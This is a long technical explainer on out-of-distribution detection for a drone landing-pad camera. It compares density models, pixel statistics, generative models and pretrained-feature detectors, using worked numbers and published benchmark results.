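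For a camera over a landing pad, the content rule has the odder consequence that a full-spectrum detector should accept images taken with tape over the lens, because tape, like fog, causes a covariate shift. The detector should also accept images taken in dim dusk, when the three models in Vinaykumar and Kamasani's experiment detected no people.

A more suitable rule is to count a variation as normal if it lies within the operational design domain (ODD) *and* tests have shown that the monitored model works reliably under it. Light rain may meet both conditions. Tape on the lens fails the first if the ODD requires a clean lens. If dusk is in the ODD but the model fails at dusk, the team has to retrain the model or narrow the ODD, because no choice of reference images will fix the problem.

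The alarm could also identify the kind of shift, rather than only report that one has occurred. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues for this because the risks and the appropriate responses differ. For instance, fog over the pad might require landing elsewhere, while a smeared lens needs cleaning.

### Pooled, mixture and conditioned models

A team that accepts both day and night images as normal still has to choose how the detector represents them. Average brightness, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), is enough to show why the choice matters. Suppose the collection has equal numbers of day and night frames, and the brightness of each group follows a bell curve. Daytime frames have a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.08, and night frames have a mean of 0.15 and a standard deviation of 0.05.

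A *pooled* model fits one bell curve to all the data, with a mean of 0.375. Its variance is the average variance within the groups plus the squared distance from each group's mean to the overall mean, or (0.08² + 0.05²)/2 + 0.225² ≈ 0.055. The standard deviation is therefore about 0.235.

A frame with a brightness of 0.36 is 3 standard deviations below the daytime mean and 4.2 above the night mean, so very few normal frames look like it. But it is only 0.06 standard deviations from the pooled mean, while a typical noon frame is 0.96 away. The pooled model therefore ranks the odd frame as *more* normal than the typical one. If the alarm goes off beyond 2.6 standard deviations, which a bell curve exceeds about 1% of the time, the model accepts every brightness from pure black to 0.98 and would almost never raise an alarm.

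A *mixture* gives each group its own curve and adds them up:

p(x) = w₁ p(x | day) + w₂ p(x | night)

The weights w₁ and w₂ are the shares of day and night images, here 0.5 each. The mixture's density at 0.36 is about 0.03, compared with 2.5 at the daytime mean, so the detector flags the frame as out-of-distribution.

Real dusk also passes through 0.36, so this mixture would flag it every evening. Adding a third curve for dusk stops those alarms but lets through a half-covered lens at noon. A fully covered lens at noon that reads 0.15 passes even without the third curve, because 0.15 is at the centre of the night curve, where the density is highest and a frame therefore counts as most normal.

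A *conditioned* model uses p(x | c), where c is side information such as the hour, the weather report or the camera's height and angle. At noon it compares the frame only with other noon frames, so a brightness of 0.15 is 5.6 standard deviations too dark. It can also accept a brightness of 0.36 at dusk but reject it at noon.

Conditioning also keeps normal frames from scoring as stranger just because their conditions are rare. If only 5% of operation is at night, the mixture's density is about 0.4 for a typical night frame and 4.7 for a typical day frame, so the night frame scores as stranger even though it is normal.

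The table applies the 2.6-deviation alarm to all three designs, measuring the mixture's deviations from the nearer curve.

| Frame | Pooled | Mixture of day and night | Conditioned on the hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal noon frame, 0.60 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Half-covered lens at noon, 0.36 | Passes | Alarm | Alarm |
| Fully covered lens at noon, 0.15 | Passes | Passes | Alarm |
| Normal noon frame, clock 12 hours wrong | Passes | Passes | False alarm |
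| Fully covered lens at noon, clock 12 hours wrong | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Real detectors involve the same choice, though they use many more measurements than brightness, often feature vectors from a neural network. Using more curves can improve detection, but not always. When Yang and colleagues used three curves instead of one for the style part of SEM, the near-OOD AUROC on the digit test rose from 0.858 to 0.885, and the far-OOD AUROC rose from 0.602 to 0.697. With a different number of curves in the content part, three style curves did slightly worse than one.

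### Data needs and wrong side information

The pooled model needs the least data, because it has only one average and one spread to estimate. The usual algorithm for fitting a mixture sorts the images into groups without day and night labels, but each group needs enough independent flights, and someone has to choose the number of curves. The algorithm may also fit a separate curve to images with an unnoticed smear.

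A conditioned model needs a reliable record of the conditions for every image. It also needs several flights in each condition, because one flight per combination of time and weather is not enough to estimate how much one foggy dawn differs from another. A smooth function, such as expected brightness given the height of the sun, makes better use of the data because each estimate also draws on images from similar conditions. The sun's height is a better input than the clock alone because six in the evening in Germany is light in June and dark in December.

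The bottom two rows of the table show the main weakness of conditioning. If the clock resets to midnight after a power cut at noon, a normal frame at 0.60 is 9 deviations from the night mean, so the detector raises an alarm on every frame. These false alarms are a nuisance, but the operator will notice them. If the lens is also covered, the detector raises no alarm, because the frame looks like a normal night frame.

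Weather reports can fail less obviously, because the nearest station may be several kilometres away and report once an hour. If it reports fog while the pad is clear, the detector may flag the clear frames and accept a smear that looks like fog. The height reading used for camera pose is probably also used to check whether the drone is within its ODD, so a single faulty sensor can undermine both checks.

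Engineers can allow for such errors by mixing in the other conditions with a small weight. If they assume a 2% chance that the clock is wrong, the density for the covered lens at noon rises from less than a millionth to 0.16, which loses part of the improvement in detection from conditioning. Running a mixture alongside the conditioned model may be more useful. A frame that passes the mixture but fails the conditioned model points to wrong side information or to a fault that resembles some other normal condition, and the operator can start by checking the clock. Setting a separate threshold for each condition is simpler, but it depends on the side information in the same way.

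### Learning from unlabelled images taken in operation

A camera in use soon records far more images than the original collection contains. Nobody has labelled them, and some show faults or strange objects. Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues (2022), in *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats*, describe such images as a mixture:

P_wild = (1 − π) P_in + π P_out

Here P_in is the distribution of normal images, P_out is the distribution of abnormal images, and π is the abnormal share, which is usually unknown. The WOODS method trains a classifier and a detector together. It trains the detector to flag as many of the operational images as possible, while flagging at most a fixed share, such as 5%, of images known to be normal. The classifier must also stay accurate.

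Suppose 100 of 1,000 operational images are abnormal. If the 5% limit also holds for the 900 normal ones, the detector can flag at most 45 of them. It can flag more than 45 images in total only by finding abnormal ones, and the best possible detector finds all 100, for a total of 145. No one has to label the operational images, but the method needs a separate set of only normal images.

Katz-Samuels and colleagues tested this with CIFAR-100 as the normal data and an abnormal share of 10%. Averaged over five kinds of OOD images, WOODS had an FPR95 of 11.5%, compared with 59.6% for the best detector trained only on normal images.

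In that test, however, the operational images contained the same kind of anomaly as the test images. When the anomalies in the operational data came from a general collection of web images, the FPR95 for photographed house numbers rose from 0.5% to 71.7%. This is worse than the 57.5% of a Mahalanobis detector that used no operational images. WOODS is therefore much better at catching kinds of anomaly that have already occurred at the site than new kinds.

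Rare anomalies are also a problem. The paper's theoretical bound on missed anomalies contains an error term inversely proportional to the fraction of frames that are abnormal. If one frame in a thousand is abnormal, this term is 100 times larger than in the main test, where 10% were abnormal. A site would need far more operational images to compensate.

Normal images in unusual conditions cause further trouble, because WOODS tries to flag them as well. Bai, Canal and colleagues (2023), in *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, add them to the mixture as a third part:

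P_wild = (1 − π_c − π_s) P_in + π_c P_covariate + π_s P_semantic

In their main experiment, half the operational images were noisy versions of CIFAR-10 pictures and a tenth showed house numbers. An ordinary classifier got 75% of the noisy pictures right, but one trained with WOODS got only 53% right.

Their method, SCONE, changes one constraint in WOODS. Both methods compute an *energy* from the classifier's outputs and flag images with energy above zero. The energy is low when the classifier responds strongly to at least one class. WOODS requires nearly all known normal images to have energy below zero, while SCONE requires their energy to be below a negative number, the margin. This pushes the normal images further from the boundary, and similar images in unusual conditions tend to move with them.

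| Margin | Accuracy on noisy images | House numbers let through (FPR95) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (WOODS) | 52.8% | 2.1% |
| −2 | 58.5% | 3.2% |
| −10 | 84.7% | 10.9% |
| −20 | 84.6% | 19.0% |

Increasing the margin up to −10 improves accuracy but makes the system miss more anomalies, and increasing it further only adds misses. On a 100-category version of ImageNet, SCONE raised accuracy on noisy images from 44% to 65%, while FPR95 rose from 10.5% to 27.1%. Bai and colleagues also prove, for a simplified classifier, that a large enough margin makes the system accept and correctly classify every shifted image, provided each one has features close to those of a normal image of the same class. A picture taken through a faint smear may also have features close to those of a normal picture, so a large margin can make the system accept it too.

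Later papers have mostly kept the WOODS setup. *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2024) and a thesis, *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025), use the same datasets and the same 10% share. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026) applies WOODS to photographs of plant diseases, but its operational data are also an artificial mix, made of held-out plant photographs and images from ImageNet-O. None of these experiments used unsorted images from a working camera.

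Conditions at a site also change over time. In *Temp-SCONE*, Naiknaware, Singh and colleagues (2025) found that SCONE performed considerably worse under new conditions. They added a penalty for large changes in the classifier's confidence from one period to the next. They report that this helped on image collections that change gradually, but gave about the same results as SCONE on unrelated datasets. At a landing pad, the method might handle a change of season better than a change of camera.

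Lee and colleagues' method, DART, updates the detector while it runs. It keeps two average feature vectors, one for normal images and one for OOD images, and scores each new image by its relative distance from the two. It then splits the current batch into two groups by score and moves each average slightly towards its group. In the corruption test on ImageNet, DART had an average AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.80 for the next best method.

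In the main tests, half of every batch was OOD, whereas a landing-pad camera may record nothing abnormal for weeks. The method still splits each batch in two, so the "OOD" average could settle on something harmless, such as shaded concrete. Lee and colleagues say very unbalanced batches can destabilise the method, though they report reliable tracking with only 1% OOD images once the averages have stabilised. A lasting fault is probably more dangerous, because a smear that stays on the lens for days appears in every frame, and the "normal" average may drift towards it. Any detector that updates itself in operation should therefore keep a fixed set of checked normal images for comparison.

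## Describing normal input from the image itself

Once a team has a checked set of normal images, it has to describe each one with numbers that a detector can compare. The brightness example above used a single number. Adding a few more simple measurements is enough to make a usable detector, while the most elaborate methods use a model that learns the statistics of every pixel. All of these methods work on the image itself, without a network trained to recognise objects. They are best at catching faults that change the whole frame, such as heavy blur or noise, though some of the more elaborate ones fail badly on fog.

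### Four measurements per image

Torens and colleagues interviewed experts on camera perception and settled on four measurements, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Measurement | Calculation | What it responds to |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Mean grey value, divided by 255 | Under- and overexposure |
| Saturation | Mean colour saturation, divided by 255 | Haze, which washes out colours |
| Entropy | How evenly the pixels spread over the 256 grey values | Low contrast |
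| Edges | Share of pixels that differ sharply from their neighbours | Blur |

The formula for entropy is:

H = −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i), summed over the grey values i = 0 to 255

Here p(i) is the share of pixels with grey value i. The measurement is H divided by its maximum, 8. It is 0 for a uniformly grey image and 1 for an image in which all 256 grey values are equally common. The team used entropy in place of contrast, which has no standard measure. Entropy is an imperfect substitute, because an image that is half pure black and half pure white has the strongest possible contrast but a measurement of only 1/8.

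To measure edges, the program applies a Laplace filter, which compares each pixel with its immediate neighbours. A pixel counts as an edge if the result is at least 25 on a scale up to 255.

The next step is to compute the four measurements for every image in the network's training data and fit a *beta distribution* to each measurement. This curve covers the range from 0 to 1 and has a density proportional to x^(a−1) (1 − x)^(b−1), where a and b determine its position and width. The daytime frames in the earlier example, with a mean brightness of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.08, give a ≈ 21.9 and b ≈ 14.6. About 1% of the area under this curve lies below 0.41 and another 1% above 0.78, so a detector could flag any image whose mean brightness falls outside these limits. The team's reason for such a cut-off is that the network has had too little training data beyond it to be trusted there.

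The limits depend on the part of the collection with the fewest images. If the images come from 20 flights, the darkest 1% may all come from one of them. Using several measurements also adds false alarms. If each of four measurements flags 1% of normal images, and any one of them can raise the alarm, up to 4% of normal images will cause alarms.

### The taped-lens test

When Torens and colleagues put tape over the lens, the edge measurement completely separated the taped images from the untaped ones. The other three measurements, brightness, saturation and entropy, could not do this because they were much the same with and without the tape.

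This is probably because the first three measurements ignore where the pixels are. Shuffling an image's pixels at random would leave its brightness, saturation and entropy unchanged. Blur mostly spreads light between neighbouring pixels, so it may change these three only slightly, but it flattens the sharp differences that the edge filter responds to.

The test shows that the edge measurement responds to heavy blur. But all the taped images come from one flight with one fault, over the same concrete and in the same week as the comparison images. A pad covered in fresh snow might also have very few edges, so the result provides little information about false alarms. It also provides little information about smaller faults, since a raindrop that removes the edges in a tenth of the frame would lower an edge share of 0.15 only to 0.135, still well within the normal range. Because the team compared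 the two groups directly, without reporting an alarm threshold, the test doesn't show how well the fitted beta distributions work.

In *Monitoring runtime input data distribution for the safety of the intended functionality*, Lee, Schätzle and colleagues (2025) tested an image-quality monitor for farm machines on a wider range of faults. Their 1,592 test images included clear, dirty, foggy, raindrop-covered and overexposed ones. The monitor sorted them into safe and unsafe with an accuracy of 97.6 to 98.9%. This is a good result, but accuracy combines false alarms and missed faults, which an operator needs to know separately.

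### Mahalanobis distance

Checking the measurements one at a time misses unusual combinations. Suppose entropy and the number of edges usually rise together, because busy scenes have more of both. An image with high entropy and few edges is then suspicious even if neither value is extreme.

The *Mahalanobis distance*, which Torens and colleagues also used, takes such correlations into account:

d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

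Here x is the list of measurements for an image and μ is the list of their averages over the normal images. Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each measurement varies and how each pair varies together. For two measurements x and y, each rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the formula becomes

d² = (x² − 2ρxy + y²) / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is their correlation. Suppose ρ is 0.8, and compare an image at (2, 2) with one at (2, −2). Every value is 2 standard deviations from the mean, so each is equally unusual on its own. For the first image, d² = (4 − 6.4 + 4)/0.36 ≈ 4.4, and for the second, d² = (4 + 6.4 + 4)/0.36 = 40.

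| Image | Ordinary distance from the mean | Mahalanobis distance | Share of normal images at least this far out |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 2.8 | 2.1 | 11% |
| (2, −2) | 2.8 | 6.3 | 2 in a billion |

The last column assumes that the two measurements follow a joint bell curve, in which case the share is exp(−d²/2).

The combined distance can also be more lenient than separate checks. A threshold of d = 3.03 flags 1% of normal images. An image at (2.7, 2.7) has a distance of 2.85 and passes, although each value is outside its own 1% limits. The distance assumes that normal images form a single cluster, so pooling day and night images causes the same problem as it did for brightness.

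With four measurements, the detector estimates only four means and ten variances and covariances. A landing-pad frame has 1280 × 960 pixels with three colour values each, so a covariance matrix for all of them would have about 7 trillion distinct entries. That is too many to estimate, so a model of whole images has to simplify in some other way.

### Autoencoders

An *autoencoder* is a neural network that compresses an image into a shorter list of numbers and rebuilds the image from that list. Engineers train it only on normal images, expecting it to learn a way of compressing that suits only those images and so to rebuild unfamiliar ones badly. The anomaly score is the *reconstruction error*, for example the average squared difference between the original and rebuilt pixels.

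The length of the list is hard to choose. *DisCoPatch* (Caetano, Viviers and colleagues, 2025) notes that if the list is too short, the network rebuilds even normal images poorly, and if it is too long, the network can learn to copy any image, including abnormal ones.

Faults that remove detail are also a problem. In *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024), Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles. This type of autoencoder has to compress images into numbers that roughly follow a bell curve. They then tested the model on artificially corrupted copies of the pictures. The AUROC was 0.86 for random noise, but only 0.22 for blur and 0.14 for fog, which means that in 86% of pairs of one foggy and one clear image, the foggy image scored as more normal. Fog removes fine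 detail, which probably makes an image easier to rebuild.

A detector that uses a *diffusion model* does not require choosing a list length. It adds noise to the image, has the model remove it, and compares the result with the original. With a small amount of noise, the detector scored 0.70 for fog in the same experiment. It was no better than guessing for changes in brightness (0.51) and contrast (0.47).

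### Likelihood and typicality

Other models assign each image a *likelihood* p(x), which is meant to be high where normal images are common. The anomaly score is then −log p(x). *Normalising flows* are a popular choice because they give the likelihood exactly. A flow converts an image x into a list of noise values z of the same length, through a series of reversible steps:

log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det ∂z/∂x|

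The first term measures how likely the noise values are under a standard bell curve. The second corrects for how much the steps stretch or squeeze the space around the image. Training adjusts the steps to make the normal images as likely as possible.

In 2019, Nalisnick and colleagues reported that such models can assign higher likelihoods to foreign images than to their own training data. Research on the problem continues, for example in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026). In an extreme case, Viviers and colleagues used the likelihood from a flow trained on CIFAR-10 to detect photographed house numbers and got an AUROC of 0.003, which means that a house number almost always had a higher likelihood than a CIFAR-10 image.

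Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem helped to explain this in 2022 by splitting the gap in average log-likelihood between normal and foreign images into parts:

E_P[log p_θ] − E_Q[log p_θ] = KL(Q‖p_θ) − KL(P‖p_θ) + H(Q) − H(P)

P is the distribution of normal images, Q is the distribution of foreign images, and p_θ is the model. KL measures how far a distribution is from the model. H is again entropy, but here it measures how varied a whole distribution of images is. The detector works on average only if the gap is positive, and a better model doesn't necessarily make it so. Even with a perfect model of normal images, which makes KL(P‖p_θ) zero, the gap can be negative if the foreign images are much simpler than the normal ones, because H(Q) − H(P) can then be strongly negative.

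A standard bell curve in 1,000 dimensions has its highest density at the centre, but practically every sample lies between 28 and 35 from it. The squared distance of a sample from the centre is the sum of 1,000 squared values that average 1, so the distance is about √1000 ≈ 31.6, with a standard deviation of 0.7. The density at the centre is about 10²¹⁷ times higher than at that distance. *Machine Learning* (2025) explains that an abnormal image nearer the peak therefore gets a higher likelihood than normal images.

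A *typicality* test flags an image if its likelihood is unusually low or unusually high:

|−log p(x) − H| > ε

Here H is the average of −log p(x) over normal images, and ε is the tolerance. In the 1,000-dimensional example, −log p(x) is a constant plus half the squared distance. Half the squared distance averages 500 over normal images, with a standard deviation of 22. For an image at a distance of 25, it is 312.5, more than 8 standard deviations below the average. Plain likelihood would rank this image as more normal than virtually every normal image, while the typicality test would flag it.

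The typicality test can also fail. A point whose 1,000 coordinates all equal 1 passes because it is √1000 from the centre, but random samples never look like that. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) uses a goodness-of-fit test to check whether the noise values look like a sample from a bell curve. Such a test could catch this point because its coordinates have no spread.

Li and colleagues object, more basically, that modelling normal images well is a different goal from detecting abnormal ones. For example, a model that learns how common each dog breed is may rate any dog as 100 times stranger than any cat, even if both are normal and the detector is meant to find other animals.

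### Results for fog, snow and frost

Viviers and colleagues designed a flow called CovariateFlow to detect changes in light, weather and image quality. It blurs an image slightly to get a smooth version, then subtracts this from the original to get the fine detail. The flow learns p(detail | smooth version), so the amount of detail or sensor noise that counts as normal can depend, for example, on how bright an area is. This is a conditioned model like those described earlier, but its side information comes from the image, so a wrong clock cannot affect it. On CIFAR-10, the average AUROC was 0.75 with conditioning and 0.66 for a flow that modelled the fine detail alone.

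The anomaly score combines the log-likelihood with the length of its gradient, which measures how steeply the likelihood changes as the pixels change. In the 1,000-dimensional example, this length equals the distance from the centre, so it is about 31.6 for normal samples and zero at the peak. Viviers and colleagues use it as their measure of typicality. The combined score adds up how far each quantity is from its average on the training data, in standard deviations:

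s(x) = |(log p(x) − μ_L)/σ_L| + |(‖∇ log p(x)‖ − μ_T)/σ_T|

The table shows the AUROC for 64 × 64 pixel images from 200 ImageNet categories, averaged over five strengths of each artificial corruption.

| Corruption | Plain likelihood | Gradient only | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.02 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Snow | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| Frost | 0.19 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Brightness | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
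| Defocus blur | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Random noise | 0.78 | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| All 15 corruptions | 0.26 | 0.62 | 0.72 |

Plain likelihood almost always scores foggy images as more normal than clear ones. Flows mostly learn how neighbouring pixels relate, and in a smooth, foggy image each pixel is easy to predict from the ones around it. The combined score largely fixes this for fog and blur, but for snow it is barely better than guessing, reaching only 0.54 even on the heaviest snow.

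How well a score works also depends on the dataset. Plain likelihood reached 0.74 for snow on CIFAR-10, well above the combined score's 0.58, but plain likelihood was worse than guessing on the ImageNet pictures. A team therefore can't tell from published results which score will work at its site, and has to test the scores on its own images.

Image size is another obstacle. Viviers and colleagues warn that resizing changes the statistics of fine detail. Shrinking a landing-pad frame from 1280 to 64 pixels across merges every 20 pixels in a row into one, which would hide a slight blur. Running the flow at full size would be slow. The combined score took about 60 milliseconds per image even on the small images of CIFAR-10, and at 15 frames per second a new frame arrives every 67 milliseconds.

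### Later methods and real weather

DisCoPatch, a later method from the same research group, uses the tendency of variational autoencoders to produce blurry images. A second network, the *discriminator*, learns to tell patches of real images from patches that the autoencoder has rebuilt or invented. This teaches it to recognise subtle losses of quality without examples of real faults. In operation, only the discriminator runs. It processes a batch of patches from a single image together, so it can use their shared statistics.

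Caetano and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.955 on corrupted ImageNet pictures. This is much higher than CovariateFlow's 0.72, but they used larger images from all 1,000 categories, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. An overall figure also doesn't show whether their method handles snow better than CovariateFlow does.

Real weather appears to be harder to detect than artificial corruption. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, also tried to detect losses of image quality, but used the internal features of an object-detection network instead of pixels. They trained a small additional network on artificially degraded pictures so that images with the same kind of damage get similar feature vectors. The anomaly score is the distance between an image's feature vector and the average for clean images. On a mix of artificial corruptions,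 the AUROC rose from 0.89 at the mildest level to 0.97 at the strongest. Normalising flows fitted to network features reached at most 0.74 in the same test.

The method's AUROC ranged from 0.64 to 0.97 on real fog, snow and rain in three driving datasets, even though Becker and colleagues kept only conditions with strong visible effects. Adding artificial weather to the training images consistently improved the results, but testing on artificial weather alone may overstate the detector's performance.

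The choice of reference images also matters. Becker and colleagues measure distance from clean images, so their score rises in heavy rain whether or not rain is within the ODD. A team that accepts rain as normal input would have to raise the threshold, and might then miss a dirty lens.

### New objects in ordinary light

Suppose a deer on the landing pad covers 800 of the frame's 1.2 million pixels. If the deer is pure black and the concrete mid-grey, the average brightness changes by about 0.0003. If all 800 pixels became edges, the edge share would rise by less than 0.001. Normal frames vary far more than this, so the four measurements can't reveal the deer at any reasonable threshold.

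Models of the whole image have similar trouble. Averaging the reconstruction error over the frame dilutes the error from the deer. The detector could look for the area with the largest error instead, but an autoencoder flexible enough to reconstruct people in different clothes and positions may also reconstruct a deer. A flow depends largely on how neighbouring pixels relate, which may be much the same in a deer's coat as in a brown jacket.

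In the benchmarks that seem to contradict this, the whole picture differs from the normal images and often comes from another collection, with its own cameras and processing. CovariateFlow's combined score separated house numbers from CIFAR-10 pictures with an AUROC of 0.90, but Viviers and colleagues themselves attribute this result to differences in imaging conditions. Caetano and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.95 for DisCoPatch on images of unfamiliar categories that are hard to tell from normal ones. An image of a deer standing on the usual concrete at noon has the same camera, light and background as the normal images, so a detector that relies on differences in these has almost nothing to detect.

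## Describing normal input with features from a pretrained network

The deer on the landing pad is hard to find from pixel statistics because it changes so few pixels. Another approach passes each image through a large neural network already trained on a huge number of varied pictures. The detector then compares the network's internal description of the image, called a *feature vector*, with those of the reference images. In tests on driving scenes, the best detectors of this kind caught both unfamiliar objects and bad weather, but the results depended heavily on which network they used.

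### Why features track content better than pixels

Suppose a painted line on the pad is 20 pixels wide and 500 pixels long, and a gust moves the drone so that the line shifts sideways by 10 pixels. About 10,000 pixels change between grey and white, compared with 800 for the deer. If each pixel changes by about the same amount, the squared pixel distance is 12.5 times as large for the harmless drift as for the deer.

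Pretrained networks are less sensitive to such shifts because their training rewards similar feature vectors for images with similar content. CLIP learned from 400 million captioned images to place each image close to its own caption and far from the others. A caption is likely to mention a deer in the image, but it rarely depends on the exact position of a line. DINO learned without captions, by producing similar outputs for different crops and altered copies of the same image.

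This training can also remove information that a detector needs. Some of the altered copies used to train DINO are blurred, so its features may respond only weakly to a smear on the lens. Only testing can show whether this matters for a given fault.

In their master's thesis with Volvo Cars, *Enhancing Safety in AI-Based Object Detection for Autonomous Vehicles*, Chen and Wang (2025) measured feature distances in a driving simulator. Images from the reference town were mostly 180 to 200 units from the centre of the training data, images from other simulated towns were 220 to 260 units away, and unrelated pictures, such as animals, were 260 to 280. The order makes sense, but the gap between towns is probably overstated because the images from the reference town came from the training set.

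### The pipeline

Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, built such a detector for road scenes. Applied to the landing pad, it would work as follows:

1. Run every reference image through the pretrained network without changing the network's weights. Keep the feature vector from a late layer, for example 768 numbers, and ignore any labels or boxes the network produces.
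2. Fit a statistical model to these vectors.
3. Run each new image through the same network and compute how poorly its vector fits the model. This is the anomaly score.
4. Raise an alarm if the score exceeds the threshold.

Only the second step involves training at the site. The team doesn't need labels or examples of faults, and the detector doesn't need access to the monitored model, which a supplier may keep secret. Chen and Wang instead took features from the monitored model itself. This saves computing time, but both the model and the detector can miss a change that barely affects the model's features.

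The network and the image preparation have to stay the same, because feature vectors from different networks are not comparable. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) plots features from two similar networks, both trained on ImageNet, and the two sets form separate clusters. If a software update replaces the network, the team has to recompute every reference vector and refit the model of normal input.

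### Five ways to model the vectors

Let z be the feature vector of a new image and z₁ to zₙ those of the reference images. The simplest model compares z with the reference average z̄:

s(x) = 1 − (z · z̄) / (‖z‖ ‖z̄‖)

The fraction is the *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. It ignores their lengths. Keser and colleagues also tried averaging the cosine similarity between z and every reference vector, which they consider too slow for real-time use. But if z and the reference vectors are first scaled to length 1, this average equals the dot product of z with the average reference vector, so the detector can store a single vector here too. Like the pooled brightness model, both versions work badly if normal images form several clusters, such as day and night.

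A *nearest-neighbour* score handles clusters better:

s(x) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

Here z₍ₖ₎ is the k-th closest reference vector. A high score means that few reference images resemble the new one. With video, the ten closest vectors may all come from the same second of one flight, so a single flight with a smeared lens can make the smear look normal. One solution is to keep only the closest vector from each flight and score the image by its distance to, say, the third-closest flight.

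A *one-class support vector machine* draws a boundary around most of the reference vectors. It first maps each vector z to φ(z) in a space with more dimensions, where a flat boundary corresponds to a curved one around the original data. It then solves:

minimise ½‖w‖² + (1/νn) Σ ξᵢ − ρ, subject to w · φ(zᵢ) ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

The direction w and offset ρ define the boundary, and ξᵢ is the penalty for a reference image outside it. The anomaly score is ρ − w · φ(z), which is positive outside the boundary. The setting ν limits the share of reference images outside the boundary, so ν = 0.01 allows at most 1%. The shape of the boundary depends on the choice of φ. Keser and colleagues chose the φ with the highest average score on the reference images (in their convention, a higher score means more normal). This criterion is questionable because different choices of φ put the scores on different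 scales.

A *Gaussian mixture* adds up several bell curves, as in the day-and-night example, but now in hundreds of dimensions:

s(x) = −log Σ πₖ N(z | μₖ, Σₖ)

Each curve has a weight πₖ, a mean μₖ and a covariance matrix Σₖ. With one curve, the score ranks images the same way the Mahalanobis distance does. Keser and colleagues chose the number of curves with the Akaike information criterion, which favors adding a curve only if the log-likelihood rises by more than the number of extra parameters. With 768 features, each extra curve adds about 296,000 parameters, so the log-likelihood would have to rise by about 100 per image for the 2,975 training images of Cityscapes, the driving dataset they used as a reference.

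The last option is a *normalising flow*, fitted to feature vectors instead of pixels. Keser and colleagues used a design called Real-NVP, in which each step splits the vector into halves x₁ and x₂ and changes only one of them:

y₁ = x₁, y₂ = x₂ · exp(s(x₁)) + t(x₁)

Here s and t are outputs of a small neural network. The logarithm of the stretching term in the flow's likelihood is the sum of the values of s, so the likelihood takes little computation.

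The earlier example with two measurements and a correlation of 0.8 shows how a step works. If s = 0.51 and t = −1.33x₁, the step gives y₂ = (x₂ − 0.8x₁)/0.6. The ordinary image at (2, 2) moves to (2, 0.67), and the suspicious one at (2, −2) moves to (2, −6). Their squared distances from the centre are now 4.4 and 40, the same as their squared Mahalanobis distances. A flow can also handle curved relationships, because s and t can vary with x₁ in any way the small network can learn.

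This flexibility can make flows unstable. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) compares two ways of detecting robot failures, a flow and a method based on predicting movement. On a table-setting task, one accuracy measure varied by ±11.7 points between training runs of the flow and by ±7.3 for the other method. A team using a flow should therefore train several and check that they rank the same images as strange.

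### Memory, computing cost and data

The table shows roughly what computing resources are needed for 10,000 reference images with 768 features each, stored as four-byte numbers. The support vector machine has ν = 0.1, and the flow is one of the larger ones Keser and colleagues considered, with four steps and hidden layers of 256 units.

| Model | Memory | Multiplications per new image | Main difficulty with the data |
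|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the mean | 3 KB | About 1,000 | Assumes a single cluster |
| Nearest neighbours | 31 MB | 7.7 million | Near-copies from the same flight |
| One-class support vector machine | At least 3 MB | At least 0.8 million | Choosing the shape of the boundary |
| Mixture of three curves | 3.6 MB | 0.9 million | Many parameters per curve |
| Normalising flow | 6 MB | 1.4 million | Results vary between training runs |

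The nearest-neighbour method would need about 550 MB to store features for all 180,000 frames from the 20 flights in the earlier example, so it makes sense to discard near-copies. Otherwise these methods add little computation, because the pretrained network itself needs billions of multiplications per image. On a data-centre graphics card with images of 2048 × 1024 pixels, Keser and colleagues measured 64 frames per second for a small version of CLIP but only 16 for the network that gave their best results. The landing-pad camera records 15 frames per second, so the second network would have almost no time to spare, even on hardware that a drone is unlikely to carry. Checking every fifth frame would be enough to detect fog or a dirty lens, but it would delay an alarm about a deer.

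The number of independent flights is a more serious limit. The average feature vectors of 20 flights differ from their overall average in at most 19 independent directions. In the other 749, the model learns only how frames vary within a flight. A new kind of weather that shifts the vectors even slightly in one of those directions can look extreme.

*Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026) describes a method that needs much less reference data. It scores an image by how much its vector would increase the diversity of the vectors already collected. The method kept its accuracy with 1% of the training images, which is still about 12,800 images on ImageNet. It also needs a classifier with known classes, so it doesn't apply directly to a landing pad.

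Faults in the reference images can make similar faults harder to detect later. Suppose a smear moves images by 10 units in a direction in which clean images have a standard deviation of 1. If 5% of the reference images show the smear, the variance in that direction rises from 1 to 5.75, and the mean shifts by 0.5. A smeared image is then 4 standard deviations from the mean instead of 10. Guo and colleagues reduce this effect by subtracting the new image's own contribution from the covariance matrix before measuring the distance. They do this only in directions where the reference images vary little, to preserve the main pattern. Their method beat the alternatives in most of their tests on classifiers, but removing images with a known smear from the reference set is simpler.

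### Results on driving scenes

Keser and colleagues tested 19 versions of four pretrained networks with all the density models above except nearest neighbours. The networks were CLIP, DINO, its successor DINOv2, and Grounding DINO, a text-guided object detector that shares little with DINO except its name. The reference images came from Cityscapes, a dataset of fair-weather street scenes from 50 cities, mostly in Germany. The normal test images came from its separate validation set.

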